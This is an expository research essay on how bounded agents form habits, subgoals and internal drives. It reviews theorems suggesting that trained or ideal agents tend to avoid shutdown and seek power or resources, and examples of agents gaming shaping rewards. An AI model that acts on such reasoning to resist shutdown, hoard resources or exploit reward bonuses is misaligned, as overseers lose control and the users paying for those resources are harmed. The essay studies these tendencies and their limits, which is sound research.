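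Repetition can have causes other than limited memory. According to *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, repeating past choices helped mice earn more, but only because they were poor at learning from rewards. In simulations with better-tuned reward learning, repetition brought no further benefit. So repetition alone doesn't show that an AI agent is short of memory. To test that, researchers would have to vary its memory and see whether the repetition changes.

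### Subgoals and bottlenecks

Stored responses are of little use to an agent that has to reach a new destination every time. It has to plan, and subgoals reduce how much it has to search. With three options at each of eight steps, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences. If the agent knows a place it should pass through halfway, it can search 3⁴ = 81 sequences for the first half and 81 for the second, or 162 in total. In a grid simulation from *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a single subgoal cut the number of squares that the search visited from 49 to 26.

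A badly placed subgoal, however, sends the agent on a detour. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put both considerations into one objective. The value of heading from a place *s* to a subgoal *z* is

*R*(*s*, *z*) = −(expected steps to *z* + expected search time)

The agent may string several subgoals together or head straight for its final goal *g*. With *Z* for the set of available subgoals, the value of being at *s* is

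*V*(*s*) = max over *z* in *Z* ∪ {*g*} of { *R*(*s*, *z*) + *V*(*z*) }, with *V*(*g*) = 0

The best set *Z* has the highest average value over all the trips the agent may have to make. The agent has to use the same set for every trip, so a place that helps with only one destination is usually a poor choice.

An imaginary town with two districts of four places each shows why bottlenecks do well as subgoals. Every place has a direct path to the other three in its district. The only link between the districts is a bridge, which has a path to one place on each side. Excluding the bridge, the town has 28 pairs of places, and the shortest route between 16 of them crosses the bridge. Using the bridge as a subgoal adds no steps to those trips and splits the search into two smaller ones. Betweenness centrality measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between others.

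The best subgoals also depend on how the agent searches. Correa and colleagues compared several search methods on all 11,117 possible connected maps with eight places. One method looks one step ahead, then starts again and looks two steps ahead, and so on until it finds the goal. The best subgoals for this method were close to those with the highest betweenness centrality. For an agent that wanders at random, the best subgoals were close to those with the most direct connections. Such an agent can lose time by using a subgoal, because it might have reached the goal by chance without passing through the subgoal first.

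The researchers tested the theory on 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 maps by making trips between its places. The places appeared in random order around a circle, and the screen showed only the connections from the current place, so people could not judge distances by eye. Afterwards, the researchers named a start and a destination and asked people which place they would visit on the way or set as a subgoal. They also asked which place people would choose for instant teleportation.

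The step-by-step search model predicted people's answers better than the rival theories of what subgoals are for, and betweenness centrality alone predicted them better still. Centrality was also a better predictor than how often each person had visited each place, so people were not just naming the most familiar places. The researchers had added short extra trips so that the effects of familiarity and centrality could be distinguished.

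Calculating betweenness centrality exactly requires finding the best routes between all pairs of places, which probably nobody in the experiment did. A learner can estimate it by sampling good routes and counting how often each place appears on them. This would be an easy way for a trained agent to acquire bottleneck subgoals, but the experiment didn't establish how people acquire them.

The evidence comes mainly from the subgoals people said they used. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had picked among the shortest routes at random. The instructions had also suggested that subgoals might help. In the 2020 paper, Correa and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which people chose the best place for a bus stop. People overwhelmingly chose bottlenecks, although according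 to the model no subgoal would reduce search on that map. A bus stop may be good because it shortens journeys, even if it doesn't make them easier to plan.

The number of exits from a place is a poor guide to whether agents will favour it. In the town, the bridge has only two exits and most places have three, yet no shortest route between other places runs through a place with three exits. In the experiment, too, the number of direct connections predicted people's subgoals less well than betweenness centrality did. But on maps without an obvious bottleneck, both people and the model preferred places from which everywhere else was close. An agent with many possible destinations has reason to favour places that keep it near all of them.

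In this model, subgoals alone don't lead an agent to hoard resources such as money and computing power, even though these also help with many goals. A subgoal is finished as soon as the agent reaches it. An agent that has crossed the bridge gains nothing by crossing it again, and every extra step lowers its score. Similarly, the subgoal "save 10,000 tokens" ends at 10,000, though that may be more or less than the job needs. But a stockpile can always grow, so an agent that values each additional token can go on saving after it has enough for the job.

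### Predictions for a trained agent

The models predict that learners with different limits will adopt different shortcuts. Researchers can test each prediction by changing the feature of the environment that the shortcut relies on.

| What is scarce | What the training tasks have in common | Expected shortcut | Change that would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for learning rules | The same cue always matters most | Decide on that cue alone | Another cue becomes more important |
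| Memory for learning rules | Each cue always points the same way | Add up the cues equally | Some of the cues reverse direction |
| Memory for responding to each situation | One action is usually right | Repeat that action | Exceptions become common or costly |
| Time for searching | Many routes pass through one place | Head for that place first | A new route bypasses it |

The first two rows apply only if training discourages complexity. Binz and colleagues' networks kept using heuristics only when they were penalised for complexity, and an agent with ample memory and experience may learn a separate weight for every cue. Scarce feedback has a similar but weaker effect, since even the unpenalised networks tended towards heuristics early in each task.

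Bottleneck subgoals should generalise well to new goals in a familiar environment, because the agent chose them to serve many goals. Habits generalise more unevenly. Moskovitz and colleagues' two-network agent learned routes to new goals faster than an agent without the penalties, because it could reuse behaviour that the goals had in common. But its default network, acting alone, kept returning to the most common goal from training.

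A similar trade-off appears when the environment changes. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents to cross a grid without falling into holes or off a cliff, and penalized them for policy complexity. Each agent faced 20 versions of the grid in turn, with the dangers in different places. A larger penalty reduced the drop in performance just after each change, but it also lowered the agent's eventual score. Agents trained with a penalty still tailored their actions to the situation when they were near the holes or the cliff edge, where mistakes did the most damage.

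If a shortage of memory causes habits, larger models should have fewer of them. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model with two billion parameters chose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The more often an option appeared in the record of past choices, the more likely the model was to choose it again, even if its rewards were low. A model with 27 billion parameters mostly avoided this habit, as the theory would predict, though a comparison of two models can't rule out other explanations. The larger model still settled too early on the best option it had tried.

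More memory may not remove that second tendency, because training can reward it. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on similar choice tasks lost less reward overall than before training, but they also committed to one option sooner and more often gave up on the best option for the rest of the task. Their average improved because committing early usually works well, but when they committed to the wrong option, they rarely found out. An assistant trained this way would probably stick with its first workable repair, even on a job long enough to justify searching for a better one.

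## When does a bounded agent do better by wanting something other than its goal?

Designers usually give an agent the same goal that they use to judge it. If the agent is bounded, they can sometimes get more of what they want by giving it a different goal. For example, an assistant that settles for its first workable repair might do better if it valued trying alternatives for their own sake, even though the company cares only about working repairs.

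### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward normally both scores the agent's behavior and guides it. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separates these roles. The designer keeps an objective for scoring the agent, and chooses an internal reward for the agent to pursue. The best internal reward is

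*R*\* = argmax over *R* in **R** of E[ *U*(*h*) | agent *G* pursues *R* in environment *M* ]

where **R** is the set of rewards the designer can choose from, *h* is the full record of what the agent observes and does, and *U* is the designer's score for that record. This is a special case of Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program, with the internal reward as the only part of the program that can vary.

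If **R** includes the designer's own objective, the best internal reward scores at least as well as that objective. An unbounded agent already gets the highest possible score by pursuing the objective directly, so any gain from a different reward must come from the agent's limits. It isn't obvious that a bounded agent would gain, since an agent that is bad at pursuing one goal will often be bad at pursuing others.

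Sorg illustrates the problem with an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 point each. Fishing is harder to learn because the agent has to carry a worm to the pond without eating it. Learning this takes about 12,000 steps. An agent with between 12,000 and 25,000 steps could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best internal reward then strongly rewards eating worms and strongly penalizes eating fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps onwards, it favors fish and penalizes eating worms, so that the agent doesn't get distracted while learning. For agents that kept the designer's ranking of fish and worms, fishing became the best strategy only at about 40,000 steps.

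### Foragers with a taste for novelty

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea in five experiments. In each, they took an agent with a particular limit, proposed a few things it might find rewarding, and used simulation to search for the weights on those rewards that best served the designer's goal.

The first agent was a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was farther away than that, every action looked equally good, so the bird moved at random.

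The researchers let the internal reward combine food with a recency reward of

1 − 1/*c*

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns 0. Repeating it after two steps earns 0.5, and after ten steps 0.9. A bird that values this tours the corridors instead of dithering, and soon gets close enough to a worm to plan the rest of the way.

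The best internal reward helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. At depth 0 it made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan can't act on any reward. It also gave no benefit from depth 8 onward. Depth 8 is the longest look-ahead this world ever requires, so the bird could always plan a path to the worm, and detours for novelty would have wasted time. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limits, which would mean that internal rewards help less once agents become strong enough for their tasks.

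In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on the same square. It could not remember which corridors it had checked. The table gives the results, averaged over runs of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for food | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
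| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded (tracks where the worm could be) | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that cared only about food did far worse than one that moved at random. It had found worms in a certain place before, so it predicted that one might be there now and kept returning to the same spot. The best internal reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and food a weight of 0.147. A bird with this reward had the same faulty beliefs about where worms were, but its preference for novelty was strong enough to override them, and it ate 65% as much as the unbounded agent.

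This taste is a full drive because the recency reward doesn't depend on food. The bird would keep touring the corridors even if worms stopped appearing.

### Avoiding places the agent can't predict

The third experiment added a dark room spanning two squares. The bird couldn't tell the squares apart, so it couldn't learn how to cross the room. A bird rewarded only for food kept entering and leaving on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side some of the time.

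Here the possible internal rewards included a term for how badly the bird's predictions had recently failed in a given place, and a bonus for rarely tried actions. The bonus for an action shrank each time the bird tried it. The bird's predictions were bad everywhere at first, so without the bonus, a bird that disliked unpredictable places might never have explored. The best weights were 0.267 for food, −0.963 for prediction errors and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. With these, the bird learned its way around and then took the longer route that avoided the dark room.

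The fourth experiment replaced the room with a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model couldn't represent this because it left out any effect of the worm's position on the bird's movement. The researchers also took the reward that worked best in each world and tried it in the other.

| Internal reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy world |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
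| Food only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the Windy world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best possible while avoiding the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rewards transferred almost perfectly. They reflect the bird's weakness rather than a particular map, so they apply wherever that weakness causes trouble. But both worlds had one bad spot and a safe way around it. If the only food had been beyond the dark room, the same aversion could have starved the bird. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

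The last experiment used a standard test problem instead of a world the researchers had built. The agent swings a two-part arm and has to raise its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. It learned faster with an internal reward for the height of the tip, except when it represented the arm's position too coarsely to use that information. This reward values height as a means, since the designer cares only about how soon the tip crosses the line.

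None of these agents could have learned to stockpile. Eating a worm satisfied the bird for only one step, and it couldn't carry worms or save energy. The researchers also chose which rewards the search could combine. The experiments show that a drive can make up for a specific weakness, such as poor memory or a faulty model, but they don't settle whether a drive to stockpile would help an agent that can store things.

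### Rewards chosen by evolution

Evolution faces a problem similar to the designer's, with reproductive success as the objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, modelled it by scoring 54,000 possible internal rewards over whole lifetimes and picking the best. They used a nearly exhaustive search and did not simulate mutation or inheritance.

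Their agents lived in a grid with two boxes, whose positions varied from one lifetime to the next. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it right after opening the box. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward for this condition gave 0.3 to 0.5 points for having just eaten. It also reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 points at the moment a box opened. This made agents play with the empty boxes, so by the time food arrived, they had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them.

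The best agents ran back and forth between the boxes, while those rewarded only for food mostly waited beside one box for it to close again. Some of the other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but these agents didn't stop to eat enough food. A reward for a means to a goal has to be weak enough that the agent still uses the means to reach the goal.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want food and sex rather than only descendants. They argue that evolution can easily make a creature enjoy food a little more, but can't easily give it knowledge of how nutrition affects its chances of having healthy children. If people understood the world perfectly, wanting only descendants would work better.

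In their model, a creature decides whether to eat something. Let Δ be the true difference that eating makes to its chance of success, and δ the creature's own estimate of that difference. Success is worth 1 to the creature, and eating gives it an extra pleasure *y*. It eats whenever *y* + δ is above zero. The best *y* satisfies

E[ Δ | δ = −*y* ] = 0

So when the creature is exactly undecided, eating should on average make no difference to its success. If its estimates are already right in such cases, the best *y* is zero, however valuable food is.

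In one of their examples, the creature's chance of success if it eats is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the creature knows it exactly. If it doesn't eat, its chance is always one in three, but it doesn't know this and guesses a random number between 0 and 1. The best value of *y*, its taste for food, is 1/3. The creature succeeds 50% of the time with no taste for food, 52.5% with the best taste, and 55.6% if it knows the true odds. The best taste therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost through ignorance.

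The best taste for a creature to have depends on its errors in close decisions, which can differ from its average error. A creature that overrates food on average may still need a taste for eating if it underrates food when undecided. If it overrates food when undecided, it needs a distaste for eating. Urges should be strongest where an action is usually right and the creature's own judgment is uninformative. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can't put off for more than a few seconds.

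A useful taste can also depend on the creature's situation. Suppose the creature judges the dangers of hunting fairly reliably, but not whether it can safely skip a meal. It then does better with a strong urge to eat food within reach and a weaker urge to go looking for food. A drive for the same resource may therefore appear in one setting and be nearly absent in another.

### Added rewards that don't change the best policy

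Extra rewards can backfire. Sorg describes how researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small bonus for moving toward it. Because moving away was not penalized, the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra

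*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over three steps, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. As the number of steps grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded, leaving −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore shift every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least some environments.

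If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the last term doesn't vanish, and the potential has to be the same at every possible ending. Suppose the company sets the potential to the number of tokens the assistant has left, and γ is 1. The assistant gains a point for each token it acquires and loses one for each token it spends. If the company resets the potential to zero after the last job, the points for unspent tokens cancel too. If it forgets, it rewards the assistant for leftover tokens, and the assistant may skimp on repairs to keep them. A bonus for acquiring tokens with no deduction for spending them would be worse, because the assistant could keep gaining points by repeatedly acquiring tokens and wasting them.

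According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics had relied on simpler bonuses that lack this protection and so can change the best policy.

### When a bounded agent needs more than a potential

Keeping the best policy the same only partly helps an agent that can't find that policy. Sorg shows that potentials are enough for some limits. If an agent's only problem is that it can't plan far enough ahead, a potential equal to each state's true long-run value fully corrects this. The potential serves the same purpose as Simon's stand-in value for the position an agent will be in when its plan ends. With this potential, the bird that could see the worm would have needed no taste for novelty, although someone would have had to work out the values for it.

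Other limits require a lasting change in what the agent wants. The bird that couldn't see the worm already planned without any limit on depth, but its faulty model led it to stay where it was, and a potential would not have changed that plan. Potentials also lose their effect in agents that learn the value of each action from experience, like those in the box experiment. For them, adding a potential is equivalent to starting with different guesses about those values, which experience gradually replaces. Singh and colleagues point out that such a bonus would have to last through thousands of steps with empty boxes to be useful.

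In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) extended the theory to rewards for learning. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced so far, not just its current state, so a designer can reward curiosity and still get the cancellation. They proved that bonuses of this form never change which way of learning is best, and that no other form guarantees this in every case.

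They also proved a result for ordinary training, where the aim is a good final policy. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the bonuses eventually stop affecting which policy is best, up to an arbitrarily small error. Such a potential must at some point almost stop rising, and from then on the agent can earn almost nothing more from it.

One of their tests used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to build up momentum to get over a hill. When the researchers rewarded the car for being far from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning. Using the greatest distance the car had reached so far, smoothed over time, prevented it and also sped up learning. In another test, an agent had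 to find the one lever out of 100 that gave a reward. A potential based on the number of different levers tried made it explore more, and it still settled on the right lever. A bonus for varied behavior kept it switching between the right lever and others.

So a designer can often give an agent a curiosity that fades once the agent has learned what it needs. This suits agents whose only handicap is inexperience. But the bird with no memory has to search again after every worm, so it would get stuck again if its taste for novelty faded. A more permanent limit strengthens the case for a permanent drive, but such a drive isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

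### Would training produce the drives a designer would choose?

Even if a drive would help a bounded agent, we can't conclude without further assumptions that training the agent for performance will produce that drive.

Finding a good internal reward takes computation that the agent could have used for planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes cases where a better internal reward merely exists from cases where finding it is worth the computation. Its agents divided a fixed amount of computing time per decision between improving their internal reward and planning to pursue it. They outperformed agents that spent all the time planning for the designer's objective, both in simple worlds designed to illustrate the idea and in the board game Othello. The search can therefore be worth the computation, at least in some tasks, but these agents had a component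 whose only purpose was to adjust the internal reward.

Most AI systems have no such component. Training adjusts a network's connections in whatever way raises its score, and a drive to seek novelty is only one way to do that. In the hidden-food task, a network could instead learn a fixed routine of checking the corridors in turn, which is a stored response rather than a drive. Or it could learn to remember where it has already looked, which would remove the limit. In Sorg and colleagues' experiment, the agent that kept track of possible worm locations ate about 55% more than the one with the best internal reward. If training can easily produce the missing ability, it is less likely to produce a drive.

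A routine and a drive can also earn the same score throughout training, and then the score gives no basis for choosing between them. Some researchers have avoided this ambiguity in game-playing agents by selecting internal rewards directly, but that works only if the agent has an internal reward.

Samuelson and Swinkels's argument applies only partly to AI. It depends on tastes being much easier to change than knowledge, which is plausible for random mutation. Training can change both in a network, and a language model has already learned a lot about what is useful for what before anyone trains it to act as an agent. Such a model is more likely to develop drives if it keeps making the same misjudgment across many training tasks and can't easily learn to correct it.

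Even then, the drive could be to spend the resource rather than accumulate it. A taste for saving would improve the assistant's score if it tends to underestimate how many tokens later jobs will need, while a taste for spending would help if it tends to overestimate them. To predict which taste training will favor, researchers would have to measure which choice turns out better on jobs where the assistant is nearly undecided between saving and spending.

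## Should a bounded agent learn to gather resources, and how many?

Whether an assistant should prefer to save tokens depends on what leftover tokens are worth to an agent that doesn't yet know its future jobs. Most of the formal work on this question is about ideal agents, which always choose the best action for their goal, and whether they would gather resources and keep their options open whatever that goal was.

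### Why more options suit more goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the power of a situation *s* by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) ]

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

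Suppose the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can pick one place and stay there forever. If it has *n* places to choose from, the best one is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. That is 1/2 with one place, 2/3 with two, and 0.909 with ten. Each extra place raises this average, but by less than the one before, and an eleventh adds less than 0.008. If each extra place also reduced the agent's average reward by 0.01, the agent should stop at nine.

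The theorems about what agents will do rely on swapping the rewards of different outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game of Pac-Man in which a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. If a goal ranks death highest, swapping death's value with that of either fruit produces a goal that favors survival. Of the six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes, four favor staying alive.

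Turner and colleagues proved similar results for larger environments. For example, if an agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, most ways of rearranging the rewards make it best to avoid any particular dead end, such as being shut down. The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that it acts optimally, and that the environment is regular enough for one set of futures to contain a copy of another.

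None of these theorems is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that ideal agents with a strong concern for the distant future tend to accumulate them. They also show that seeking power can be a detour. In one small environment, a long route keeps three final states available, while a shorter route leads to only two of them. The long route offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the short one is best for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because an agent that already knows which final state it wants often doesn't need the extra option.

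### Agents that are less than ideal

Turner and Tadepalli showed that this kind of argument works even if agents aren't optimal. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each goal that leads to the smaller set has *n* rearrangements that lead to the larger one, with no overlap between them, then at least *n* times as many goals lead to the larger set. A program that takes the same action regardless of its goal is not retargetable.

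A learning algorithm needs some ability to be retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, a learning system from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward for items in other rooms could get it to leave. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to find a sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

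Training also rules out some goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the goals that remain, which are those that would have produced the same behavior in every situation the agent met in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both remain possible.

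Suppose the agent then enters a completely new situation, where it can shut down or go to any of *n* places that it can keep revisiting. If all the remaining goals are equally likely, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of them lead it to avoid shutdown. With four such places, that is 80%. Krakovna and Kramar also assume, among other simplifications, that the agent learns a goal at all, that it cares enough about the distant future, and that it can't return to any situation it knows from training.

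### Money, energy and computing power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) connects power to resources more directly. It describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A resource such as money, energy or computing power might expand this set by improving the agent's chances at whatever it tries. Any agent that maximizes expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others would then gain from the resource, and would accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

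Tarsney concedes that applying this result to real resources takes "quite a bit of idealization". Most choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so we can't tell which choice gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

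| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three of the four outcomes are good) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (only one outcome is good) | 33% | 50% |

Tarsney proved that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. It is weaker when many agents compete and seeking power is risky.

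### From worth having to worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also imagines an ideal agent with randomly chosen desires, but finds only three biases. The agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, that keep its desires intact, and that give it more choices later on. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

One reason is that a resource can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but trying to become one takes a lot of time and usually fails. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources delays the delivery. Gallow also thinks that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. Tarsney replies that even simple results can be informative, because they imply that agents will give up other things or take risks for power.

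Comparing plans one at a time can also hide what they have in common. Suppose an agent has ten plans and nine of them begin with earning money. If its desires are equally likely to favor any of the ten, it will start by earning money nine times out of ten. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow replied that plans for seeking power may be more numerous but also leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a particular decision.

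*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, partly because they mainly concern shutdown and leave resource gathering as a conjecture.

Thorstad also objects to predicting what an agent will do by counting possible futures. Suppose that instead of shutting down, an agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements of the agent's rewards favor going there, which would make dangerous agents easy to contain. But the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do if it would see all of Dreamland as much the same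 as being shut down. Similarly, twenty blocks of computing time allow more possible futures than ten, but this gives the agent no reason to want the extra ten if it doesn't care about the differences between those futures.

Another problem is that rearranging an agent's goals may produce goals it was never likely to have. Thorstad gives the example of a person who helps an old lady cross the street. There are many ways to harm her, but that doesn't make the person's preference for helping a matter of luck. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies the point to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all the remaining goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Language models also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

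Turner, the lead researcher behind the theorems, now accepts part of this criticism. He argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that any prediction about power-seeking needs assumptions about how an AI system selects its plans. A commenter replied that counting can still give a good first approximation. For example, someone who closes a sliding door between two containers of gas won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven.

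Counting arrangements works for gas because closing the door in an ordinary way doesn't favor unusual ones. Training, however, favors some behaviors over others, so counting possible behaviors is most plausible for situations that training never tested. Even there, a network may generalize in a predictable direction.

Many of Thorstad's objections address the claim about disempowering humanity. But an agent can hoard resources without threatening anyone, as when an assistant reserves twice as much computing time as it can use. The objection about rearranged goals applies to this milder behavior too. To predict it, we need to know what extra resources did for the agent during training.

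### What limits change

Limits on computation make some resources less useful. Turner and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two rooms. The first leads to two final states that are easy to reach. The second leads to three, but two of those can be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An ideal agent has more power in the second room, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden states, so it has more power in the first. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, this agent can expect an average reward of 2/3 in the first room and 1/2 in the second.

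Gallow points out that having more options can also make decisions harder. And if an assistant's repairs stop improving after 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it has no use for more on the same job.

On the other hand, a limited agent often can't foresee what it will need, so it has a reason to keep a reserve. It also can't calculate what every unit of that reserve will be worth, but it can use the amount it holds as the kind of stand-in value that Simon suggested. This works best under three conditions:

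- *The resource is visible.* The agent can read its balance without having to think about future jobs.
- *It is storable.* What the agent gathers now will still be there when it needs it.
- *It is useful for many unknown tasks.* The agent doesn't have to predict which task will come next.

Money and computing credits often meet all three conditions. Some chess programs similarly count pieces to estimate their chances of winning. A count becomes less reliable if storage is expensive, the resource decays, extra units soon stop helping, or the agent has little time left to use them.

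### How much to gather: a worked example

The following figures are invented to show how these conditions interact. Suppose the assistant has to reserve blocks of computing time before each job. Each block costs 1 point. The job is equally likely to need any whole number of blocks from 0 to 10, and the assistant loses 4 points for each block it is short. Unused blocks expire. If it reserves *S* blocks, where *S* is at most 10, its expected cost is

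*S* + 4 × (10 − *S*)(11 − *S*)/22

An agent that reserves nothing loses 20 points on average. The best reserve is 8 blocks, with an expected loss of 9.09 points. The eighth block is needed in 3 jobs out of 11, so it saves 4 × 3/11 = 1.09 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point lost by reserving it. The ninth saves only 0.73 points, and an eleventh would save nothing.

The average job needs only 5 blocks, and an assistant that reserves 8 will have some left over in 8 jobs out of 11. Leftovers alone are therefore not a sign of hoarding. If the assistant could foresee exactly what each job needed, it would reserve that amount and lose 5 points on average. It should make such a forecast if forecasting uses up less than 4.09 points.

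A much cruder rule is to take every block available. How well it works depends on the supply.

| Rule | Expected cost with 10 blocks available | Expected cost with 20 blocks available |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Foresee the need and reserve exactly that | 5, plus the cost of forecasting | 5, plus the cost of forecasting |
| Reserve 8 | 9.09, plus the cost of finding the threshold | 9.09, plus the cost of finding the threshold |
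| Take everything | 10 | 20 |

With 10 blocks available, taking everything loses only 0.91 points more than the best reserve. If finding the threshold takes more than 0.91 points off the score per job, and forecasting takes off more than 5, taking everything does best in training. Its flaw appears only when the supply grows; with 20 blocks available, it is no better than reserving nothing.

An agent could learn this rule by giving every block the same value. The first ten blocks save 20 points, an average of 2 per block, which is twice the 1 point the agent gives up for each. An agent that values every block at 2 points will take as many as it can get. To stop at 8, it has to learn that later blocks are worth less than earlier ones.

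An agent facing stable conditions should learn the threshold rather than the crude rule, because it can find the threshold once and reuse it. If the agent loses 50 points finding it, using it makes up the loss after 55 jobs, and training usually involves many more jobs than that. Training is more likely to produce the crude rule if prices and needs keep changing, because the agent would then have to recalculate the threshold for each job.

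Varying the supply in training would also help. If half the training jobs offered 10 blocks and half offered 20, the crude rule, "take everything", would lose 15 points on average, 5.91 more than the best reserve. But if the supply is always 10, "take ten" and "take everything" produce the same behavior and so get the same training score. This is a small version of Krakovna and Kramar's problem. The agent then learns whichever rule its network picks up more easily.

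Being able to store unused blocks raises the best reserve by at most 2 blocks, from 8 to 10. A block that lasts until the next job saves the assistant from buying a new one for 1 point. The best reserve is 8 if the chance of lasting is below 1/3, 9 if it is between 1/3 and 0.7, and 10 if it is higher. Charging for storage has the same effect as making blocks more likely to decay. Even with perfect storage, an eleventh block brings no gain, because the assistant can buy it later for the same 1 point. On the last job, the best reserve goes back to 8.

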